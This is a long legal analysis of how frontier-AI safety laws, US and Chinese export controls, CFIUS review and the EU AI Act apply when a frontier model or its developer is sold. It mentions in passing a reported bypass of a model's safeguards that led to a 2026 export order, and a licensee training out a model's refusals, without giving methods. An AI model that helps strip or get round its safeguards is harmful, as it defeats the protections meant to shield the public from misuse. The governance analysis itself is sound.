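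Whether C is a frontier developer depends on whose computing operations count toward the threshold. If only C's count, it has used one hundredth of the threshold amount, and would need to use more than a third as many operations as A's entire training run to qualify. If A's count too, a single operation of fine-tuning would be enough in theory. Oddly, a student who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on a rented machine and shared the result would then have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents to the state. D would also become a frontier developer as soon as its engineer trained out the model's refusals. That result is more attractive as policy, but it is hard to find support for it in the statute's wording.

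The purpose of the laws favours the broad reading, because both define catastrophic risk to include risk from storing and using a model, which a buyer would do. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally, though the amended New York text has no such requirement. The narrow reading still seems clearly stronger if C leaves the weights untouched. If C fine-tunes them, as most companies that buy a frontier model would, the answer is uncertain enough that C should assume the laws apply.

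If C has already trained a frontier model, most of this uncertainty disappears. C is already a frontier developer, and its safety framework must apply to its frontier models, which in ordinary English include one it has bought. The gap is therefore widest for buyers that have never trained a frontier model, such as investment funds or industrial groups, and they probably have the least experience of keeping one safe.

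### What the sale does to the seller and its staff

A remains a frontier developer after selling everything, because it "has trained" a frontier model. Its remaining duties are less clear. A developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models". If "its" refers to ownership, nobody has to report an incident with this model after the sale. If "its" refers to who trained the model, A must report incidents that only C would know about. To avoid both problems, a contract between A and C should require C to report incidents and to tell A about them.

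The sale itself may also require A to publish a transparency report. Under both laws, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. Delivering weights to a buyer fits that description. If A had not yet released the model, it would have to publish the report no later than delivery, unless C was acquiring the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The definition does not exclude private sales, though the legislators were probably thinking of product launches.

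A sale can also change which duties apply to a developer. The strictest apply to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only they must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the main civil penalties in both laws apply only to them. If A had revenue of $300 million last year, it is below the threshold. If C's group had $4 billion, A would apparently become a large developer when the sale closes, although the text leaves some doubt about whether a new affiliate's revenue from the previous year counts. Conversely, a large group that owned A could reduce A's duties by selling it to a smaller group.

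Staff could also lose some whistleblower protections. SB 53 protects employees who manage critical safety risks from retaliation by a frontier developer when they report catastrophic dangers. If those employees move to C in an asset purchase, and C is not a frontier developer, they lose SB 53's protections but keep California's general whistleblower protection. The New York law does not include whistleblower protection.

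### The buyer clause that New York dropped

Under an earlier version of the New York State Legislature's bill, the recipient of a frontier model would become the large developer, with all the duties that followed, if the person transferring it gave up the full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell it, and kept none. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2025), the clause was still there when the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

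Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the amending bill passed both chambers and became law on 27 March 2026. It replaced the entire original article with ten new sections, none of which contains the buyer clause or anything equivalent. In New York, C can therefore also argue for the narrow reading on the ground that the legislature passed a clause covering buyers and then removed it. This argument is weakened because the legislature replaced nearly everything to match California's SB 53, and may have dropped the clause only because SB 53 had no counterpart.

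A could have avoided the dropped clause by keeping a small right, such as permission to go on using the model internally, and the clause would not have covered D or any other licensee. Baker McKenzie discusses it alongside the exemption for universities, which suggests that one of its uses was to stop a company from escaping the law by buying a model that a university had trained. The same early version would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its users, and let courts disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability. Neither provision is in the amended law.

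### The disclosure statement in section 1428

New York's final text deals with changes of ownership through disclosure. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", or when the reported information changes materially, whichever comes first. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who holds an interest of 5 per cent or more, or has held one in the past five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only holders of 50 per cent or more.

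After a share purchase, A still owns the model, but C's arrival changes the list of A's owners, so A must still renew. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the trigger as a change in ownership, which is close enough for this purpose.

The section does not specify who renews the statement after an asset purchase. A filed the original but no longer has the model, and C has the model but may not be a large frontier developer. Parts of the section suggest that C should renew, because they refer to the filer as "such owner" and require details about its "predecessors", as though the owner were also the developer. The regulator can also fine "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without the required statement. C could reply that the section requires statements only from large frontier developers, so anyone else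 has no statement to file. The wording may be careless drafting rather than a rule for buyers, but it makes it risky for C to stay silent.

The specific fine for delay is small: $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year. A large developer that fails to file a required document also risks a penalty of up to $1 million from the attorney general, and up to $3 million for later violations. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, so it could decide who files after an asset sale without waiting for the legislature.

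Illinois has adopted a similar law, which also takes effect on 1 January. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The version of the bill that one chamber passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, again defines developers by their role in training, as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model.

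### Controls that depend on who the owner is

C's parent is in another country, so the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may review the purchase. CFIUS is a group of US federal agencies that examines deals giving foreigners control over US businesses. It can review a share purchase, a merger or the purchase of assets that make up a working business. A licence of the weights alone would usually fall under export control rather than CFIUS review. C must file with CFIUS at least 30 days before closing in some cases, including many in which A's technology would need an export licence to reach C's parent.

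In other cases filing is voluntary, but CFIUS can open a review after the deal has closed. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the app Musical.ly and merged it into TikTok. Nearly three years after the purchase, in 2020, the president ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business. CFIUS can also approve a deal with conditions. For A, it might require that only US citizens in a separate unit hold the decryption keys, in which case C would own the model but not control access to it.

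Another control depends on ownership percentages. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that cannot receive certain US goods and technology without a licence. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends these restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of C's parent and another owned 25 per cent, the parent would be subject to the rule even if neither controlled it. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027 and leaves public comments on the rule to be addressed in later rulemaking. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, a deal that C signs in December 2026 could come under the rule before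 it closes in February 2027.

Developers also set ownership limits. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners from regions it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The bar includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions. A stake of exactly 50 per cent therefore meets the threshold in the Affiliates Rule but not Anthropic's, although it may still amount to control.

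Under a limit of this kind, a customer can lose access because of a sale it took no part in. But the developer has to notice the sale, and it can cut off only what it hosts. If A adopted the same policy and a barred company bought D, A could close D's online accounts but could not switch off the copy on D's premises. The policy would be even weaker against a buyer of A itself, who could order A to repeal it.

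### xAI's move into SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in exchange for SpaceX shares. Musk already controlled both companies, so ultimate control of the weights hardly changed. His announcement was mostly about plans for data centres in orbit and did not mention xAI's safety commitments, although xAI had published a risk management framework in August 2025.

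The announcement's silence on xAI's commitments had little immediate effect under SB 53 as long as xAI survived as a subsidiary. xAI was still the company that had trained the models, and SpaceX's revenue now counted towards the $500 million threshold. A later transfer of the weights from xAI to SpaceX would raise the same problem as an asset purchase, at least until SpaceX trained a frontier model itself. The public could not tell from the announcement whether SpaceX had accepted xAI's commitments, intended to revise them or had not considered the matter.

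### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft has extensive rights in OpenAI's models without owning the company. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of its for-profit business. The two companies announced that Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and would include models developed after artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's confidential research methods would expire sooner, but its rights in the model weights would last the full period. The companies revised the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider.

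On safety, the 2025 announcement said only that the rights to later models came "with appropriate safety guardrails". It did not define the guardrails or say who would decide whether they were adequate. The 2026 announcement covered money, cloud services and the licence. Neither explained the role of a joint Deployment Safety Board, which the companies had earlier set up to approve releases of their most capable models.

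There is some evidence that such a board needs firm contractual backing. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint review board with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. This was a single lapse in 2022, but Microsoft had agreed to the joint review and had good reason to protect the relationship. A's licence to D should therefore name the person whose approval D needs and state what happens if D proceeds without it.

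### What C should check before closing

Several of these checks could change the price or the form of the deal, so C should begin them before it signs:

1. **C's own owners.** C should trace every holding in its parent, add up the shares of listed companies, and repeat the exercise just before closing. It should ask early whether it has to file with CFIUS.
2. **A's export history.** Five years is a sensible minimum, because that is the usual limitation period for export penalties. C needs to know who outside the US received weights, code or access, and under which licence. If it finds violations, A can report them to BIS before closing, which normally reduces the penalty. A promise by A's shareholders to reimburse C is useful, but it does not bind BIS.
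3. **Licences and consents.** C should list the export licences that need a transfer under section 750.10, and the contracts that a change of control could end. B's hosting agreement and D's licence come first, since those two companies hold copies.
4. **Safety records.** C should obtain A's full framework, test results, incident reports and any promises to regulators. The published versions may omit sensitive material, which both state laws require developers to keep for five years.
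5. **Who will be the developer.** In an asset purchase, the contract should oblige C to act as the frontier developer from closing, whatever the statutes mean. C should publish its own framework by that day and agree with A on who renews the New York statement.
6. **The people.** C should find out which of A's staff run the safeguards and hold the keys, and whether they intend to stay.

C should make these checks without receiving the weights. If A lets engineers from C's parent inspect the model during negotiations, that may itself be an unlicensed export, and the engineers would keep what they learned even if the deal collapsed. C can instead choose the tests, have A's staff or an independent US laboratory appointed by C run them, and wait for every approval before getting access itself.

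## Moving a capability across borders

Whether A exports its model by showing it to C's engineers depends on definitions in the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Four terms cover most cases:

- An export means sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including over a network.
- A reexport means sending it on from one foreign country to another.
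- An in-country transfer means a change of end use or end user within one foreign country.
- A deemed export means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. Companies formed under foreign law count too. A company formed in the US does not become a foreign person when foreigners buy it. A would therefore remain a US person under C's ownership, but C's parent and its foreign engineers would be foreign persons.

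BIS gives controlled items an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an export needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the recipient and the use. Items with no specific number can go to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, listed companies or certain military users.

Weights fit most of these definitions well. When A copied its weights from the US to B's data centre in Ireland, it exported them. B would be reexporting them if it sent that copy to C's parent, because an item made in the US stays under the regulations wherever it goes. Giving the copy to another Irish company would be an in-country transfer.

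Giving a copy of the weights to a foreign engineer in California is a harder case. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Weights don't closely resemble either kind of code. Handing over the file is a deemed export if weights count as technology, but if they count as object code, there is no export until the file leaves the country.

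Hosted access fits the definitions badly. A user in Dublin who queries the model in Virginia sends and receives text, while the weights stay in Virginia. Under the regulations, a release happens only when an inspection or exchange reveals technology or source code. Someone who asks A's model to find a flaw in a program learns about the flaw but nothing about the weights. On that reading, A exports nothing by serving foreign users unless an answer itself contains controlled technology, but the US government took the opposite view in June 2026.

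AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so deemed exports can happen in ordinary work. If a Brazilian engineer reads A's unpublished training code in California, that is a deemed export to Brazil. If she reads it in B's Dublin office, it is a deemed reexport. There is no deemed export or reexport to an administrator who could open the files but never does.

### When handing over the key is the export

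Since 2016, section 734.18 of the regulations has excluded some encrypted data from all these definitions. Sending, taking or storing software or technology is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender's own secure systems to the intended recipient's, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least equally effective.
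- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

A could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights on rented disks in Ireland without exporting them. Even a technician there who copied the encrypted file would have received no technology.

The exclusion does not cover running the model, because running it puts readable weights in Ireland. B's working copy is therefore an export, although an encrypted backup in the same building may not be.

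Under section 734.19, anyone who would need a licence to transfer software or technology needs a comparable one to transfer "access information", such as a decryption key or password, if they know that doing so will release the software or technology. Suppose A sends encrypted disks to C's parent during the negotiations and the key after closing. The disks may cross the border without any export taking place, and the export happens when the key arrives. A common type of key is only 32 bytes long and could be read out over the telephone, so a compliance team that watches only for large file transfers would miss the export.

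### The control on weights that never operated

In January 2025 BIS created ECCN 4E091, the first ECCN specific to model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some models. ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the California and New York laws. It did not cover published weights or the weights of closed models weaker than the best open one.

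Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, finds some irony in the exemption for open models, which rests on the fact that they are practically impossible to contain once published. A developer might have needed a licence to send a single copy to a vetted defender abroad, but not to publish the weights for everyone.

The AI Diffusion Rule required companies to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in that period about which parts of the rule were still valid. On 19 November 2026 BIS removed ECCN 4E091 along with most of the rest of the rule.

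C's review of A's export history may find weights that A sent abroad without a licence during those 18 months. BIS is unlikely to punish companies for ignoring a rule it had publicly promised not to enforce. C should still ask for a list of these exports, because the promise did not repeal the rule.

### The order of June 2026

Five months before BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the Commerce Department controlled two AI models through a letter to their developer rather than through that entry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included access by any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's foreign employees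 in the United States. Officials had learned of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and feared that it would expose the underlying model's cyber abilities.

Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because Commerce privately informs one company that it needs a licence for something others may do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China. Commerce had not previously used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

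Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A company can estimate a user's location from their network address, but this does not distinguish a French citizen in Chicago from an American next door. Many people also use a model without logging in to the developer's service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude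 Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees may reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or autonomous agents that call it.

On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, probably because the government could approve its users by name but could not do so for Fable 5.

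Another developer announced on the same day that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. This affected foreign customers much as a licence requirement would, but Mayer Brown's account mentions no export order.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown began. Mythos 5 was at first available only to the approved US organisations. The government still had a say in who else got access, because Anthropic continued to coordinate with it on admitting others, including foreign partners.

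In the same announcement Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will provide staff to help with testing.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and pass on its threat reports before publication.
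- It will create teams and set aside computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic did not describe these as conditions for lifting the order, and they partly continue the testing it had done with the government for nearly two years.

The two sides had disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic reported that less capable models could do everything Fable 5 had done in the reported case. If so, the order restricted something that foreign users could already get elsewhere. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale that would score a bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A common scale might have led to a narrower order, though it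 would not have settled whether Commerce had the legal power to act.

### Whether access counts as an export

The policy argument for the government's position is that a foreign intelligence service can use a model to break into networks without having its weights, as long as it can send the model requests. If only the weights count as an export, the control does not cover the most common way of using the capability. Reddie notes that the weights of leading US models usually stay in the United States while people around the world use the models. Mayer Brown, though critical of the order, accepts that public reports give a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

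The legal argument is weaker. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on three BIS advisory opinions saying this, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website when the order came out. An agency can change its interpretation, and none of these opinions was written with a model that finds software flaws in mind, but a private letter to one company is a poor way to announce the change to a whole industry.

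Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, when it could not have meant AI models of this kind.

Each of the two legal grounds has a difficulty. The 2018 Act provides for an interagency process with public comment to identify emerging technologies, and a private letter bypasses the public comment. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered citizens of every country, including close allies.

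Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS express power to regulate remote access to items under the export regulations. On 30 June, while the bill was still pending, Mayer Brown took it as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

A court could also settle the matter. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion, an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued to cancel the order and block its enforcement. Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. This is one of the few claims available, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the statute usually used to challenge federal agencies.

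The controls ended on 30 June, so the government can also argue that the case is moot because there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could answer that Commerce ended the controls voluntarily and could issue another letter at any time. If the court dismissed the case as moot, other developers would still not have an answer to the main question, whether serving a foreign user can be an export.

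Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead place models above a published technical threshold in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know in advance which models were covered, although this would not by itself establish that access is an export.

### Controls that stay with the chips

In November 2026 BIS restricted some remote access by attaching a condition to the hardware, without claiming that access is an export. Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

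"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. A provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among small sites, because BIS adds up the performance of data centres that share resources as a single system.

The condition also applies after the original sale, even if the current holder had no part in it. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers later reexports and in-country transfers, including a change from a permitted use to a restricted one. Suppose an Irish company buys chips for weather forecasting and sells them to company B, which later rents them to a large Chinese customer. B would need a licence, even though neither B nor the chips have left Ireland. The condition still applies if the chips are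 built into a foreign-made server.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

The rule is close to a duty attached to the item itself, and it suits chips better than weights because weights are easy to copy.

The rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) covers chips and servers, not models, despite the title. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Ireland may therefore trigger the rule whatever it runs on them. The same company could query A's model through B without triggering the rule, as long as B was serving A and not renting the chips to the Chinese company.

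### Chinese controls on technology that leaves

China also restricts technology transfers, and two recent deals have tested its power to stop them. Its main instrument is the Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), which has a list of technologies that may not leave China and a much longer list of those that may leave only under restrictions.

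#### Manus

The start-up Butterfly Effect began in China in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. That summer it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it on 29 December for about $2 billion. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Beijing had blocked the deal on national security grounds by May 2026, despite the company's move to Singapore.

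Meta then had to reverse a completed purchase. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported in June that Meta had put up a data firewall and told its staff to stop using Manus, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the acquisition, citing regulatory requirements in unnamed regions. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the original founders were running the company independently again by September.

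The parties could return shares and delete data, but Meta's engineers would keep what they had learned. Meta owned Manus for more than five months before the firewall was reported. Much of an agent's value may lie in engineering methods that a colleague can learn in conversation. A government that wants to stop this kind of transfer therefore needs to act before the deal closes.

#### TikTok

In August 2020, two weeks after the US president ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance could still sell the business, but it needed Beijing's permission to transfer the algorithm that chooses which videos users see.

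The two governments eventually accepted a licence for the algorithm instead of a sale. A Chinese official had said in September 2025 that the deal would include a licence, and Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) reported in December that China had approved it. The deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent of the new US venture, which was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud.

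This arrangement separates ownership from possession and control, so China can say a Chinese company still owns the technology and the US can say an American-controlled venture runs it. It is less clear who will supply future improvements. If the venture wants ByteDance's next algorithm, Beijing may have to approve another transfer. If the venture develops its own, its version will gradually diverge from the original.

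In August 2026 the US lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices. *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, cited experts who took this as a sign that the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. Europe may now repeat the dispute. *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that the two governments want European owners for TikTok's EU business because of concerns about the Chinese state's access to data. TikTok says the plan has no merit. A forced sale would again raise the question of whether Beijing would let the algorithm go with the business.

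#### The draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 as banned and 26 as restricted. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day of the announcement, before the rules were final.

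According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV gave three thresholds for applying the draft to large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the global top ten. A new model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold. The training threshold is the same one BIS used in ECCN 4E091 and removed a month later.

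Some of the draft's controls depend on a model's training data or an agent's purpose. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country, and those trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size. The draft would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and restrict other agents above a performance threshold. An agent like Manus might fall into the restricted group, so a future buyer would have clearer warning than Meta did.

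The draft treats access quite differently from the American order of June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but excludes access through APIs, websites, apps and online software services. Open-source releases would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The CCTV-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing.

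Commercial interests probably explain much of this difference, since the exclusion lets Chinese developers keep selling to foreign customers. The exclusion may not last for the strongest models. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The commerce ministry also cited the use of AI to write malicious software as one reason for the October draft, a concern similar to the American one about Fable 5.

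### C's purchase, step by step

The first case assumes that C's parent is in a country friendly to the US and that no listed company or military user is involved. The table compares the position in December 2026 with what it would be if Commerce sent A a letter like the one of 12 June.

| Step | Today | Under a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|
| C buys A's shares | No export licence, though CFIUS may review the deal | The same |
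| The parent's engineers test the model through B | No licence, if access is not an export | Licence |
| A sends the weights, or a key to them, to the parent | An export, but probably no licence | Licence |
| B sends its Irish copy to the parent | A reexport, but probably no licence | Licence |
| C's Irish subsidiary takes over B's copy | An in-country transfer, but probably no licence | Licence |
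| A's foreign staff in California keep working on the model | Probably no licence | Licence, unless Commerce exempts them |
| D's foreign staff keep using D's own copy | Probably no licence | Unclear, because the letter is addressed to A |

The entries marked "probably" depend on how A classifies its model. An existing control, ECCN 4D004, covers software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run. A general-purpose model is probably not specially designed for this. That is harder to argue for a version that A has tuned to write exploits. A should get a formal classification from BIS before it sends the restricted version to anyone abroad, and C should make that a condition of closing.

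A letter could require A to cut off foreign users and foreign staff within hours, well before anyone moved the weights. A knows which organisations use the restricted version and could ask them for their employees' nationalities in advance. It doesn't know the nationalities of the public, so it would probably have to shut down the general version, as Anthropic did. C would then be buying a company whose main product was offline. The purchase contract should state whether C can withdraw or renegotiate in that case, and how long it must wait for the controls to be lifted.

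A letter addressed to one company does not cover a copy held by another, such as D's. Commerce could write to D too, but only if it knew that D had a copy. A should therefore be ready to give the government a list of everyone who holds its weights. A should also stop sending updates to D until it knows whether D's foreign staff would receive them.

The answers change if C's parent is in China. A still might not need a licence to send ordinary, unlisted technology there, but the risk of a military user would be much greater, and the encryption exclusion would not cover weights stored there. The November rule could also affect B, because once C owned A, B's Irish data centre would be providing computing power to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. If A used more than about 760 H100s at that data centre, B would apparently need a licence to continue, even though B had sold nothing and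 A was still running the same model. B's hosting contract should therefore require A to give notice before any change of ownership, early enough for B to apply for a licence or move A's work to Virginia, where using the chips involves no export.

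## Working out who the provider is under EU law

A is in California, but the EU's AI Act applies to it too because it serves European customers from B's Irish data centre. The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, bind only the provider. The European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market. The employer is not the provider and does not have to check that the model complies.

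Under the AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own brand, even free of charge. Placing on the market means first supplying the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these definitions to particular cases. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it does so on the basis of the guidelines. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a recall.

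The provider's role is more demanding for A than for most developers. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to public safety, health or the EU market. A's model was trained with 30 times that many. Throughout the model's life, its provider must therefore evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

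### The developer sells under its own name

A is the provider because it developed the model and supplied it first. Hosting the model does not make B the provider, although it can change which safeguards run around the model. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is also the provider. Copying a model onto a customer's own computers also counts as placing it on the market if that is its first supply in the EU.

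If A had paid another laboratory to train the model, A would still be the provider. The Commission decides case by case who was in charge of development, based partly on the contracts.

If C buys A's shares, A remains the provider. If C buys A's assets, including the model, the answer is less clear, because C neither developed the model nor was the first to supply it, and none of the guidelines' examples covers a company that buys a finished model. Read literally, the definition means that A is still the provider of a model it no longer has and must keep assessing the model's risks. The Commission would have good reason to treat C as the provider, since only C could perform the duties. But C could argue that the definition does not cover it, as it could under the US definitions of a developer. The sale contract should therefore require C to act as the provider and to tell the AI Office, the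 part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it is doing so.

### Another firm puts its name on the model

Suppose C licenses A's model instead of buying the company, and sells it unchanged in the EU under C's own brand. A remains the provider on the wording of the Act. C did not develop the model or commission it, and C's launch is not the first supply because A has already supplied the model in the EU.

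*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and sold them under a new name. The company was unsure whether its brand made it a model provider, but decided it was not one because it had added only instructions and document search, which hardly changed the model's risks. No regulator has confirmed that conclusion, but it fits the guidelines.

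Developers can try to settle by contract who the provider is. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests a licence term that makes a customer the provider if it releases a modified model under its own name. Such a term would help A recover money from C, but the Commission would still apply the Act's definition of a provider.

### A downstream firm builds the model into a system

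The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds parts such as a user interface. If A supplies its model to C in the EU and C builds it into a product, A is the provider of the model and C is usually the provider of the system. C must then follow the separate rules for AI systems, such as making sure people know they are dealing with a chatbot. If A builds its model into its own chatbot, A is the provider of both.

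These roles can change with how a product is delivered. Endal and colleagues also describe Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks and insurers. The company obtained a legal opinion that its role could depend on how each client deployed the software. Unique AI hosts the software itself for most clients, and in those cases it considers itself a distributor.

### The developer excludes the EU

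A developer can become a provider in the EU without selling anything there. If developer A supplies its model to C in another country, and C builds the model into a system it sells in the EU, the guidelines treat A as the model's provider.

A can avoid this only by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in systems intended for the EU. If C brings the model into the EU anyway, C becomes its provider. C would then have to give the AI Office documents about training that A carried out, but the Act would not require A to supply them because A is not a provider. C should therefore bring in such a model only if a contract entitles it to that information.

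An exclusion would come too late for A's current model, which is already on the EU market, but could work for its next one. The guidelines discuss only firms that build the model into a system, so it is less clear who the provider is when a firm brings in the bare model and resells it.

### A firm modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing operations used to train the original.

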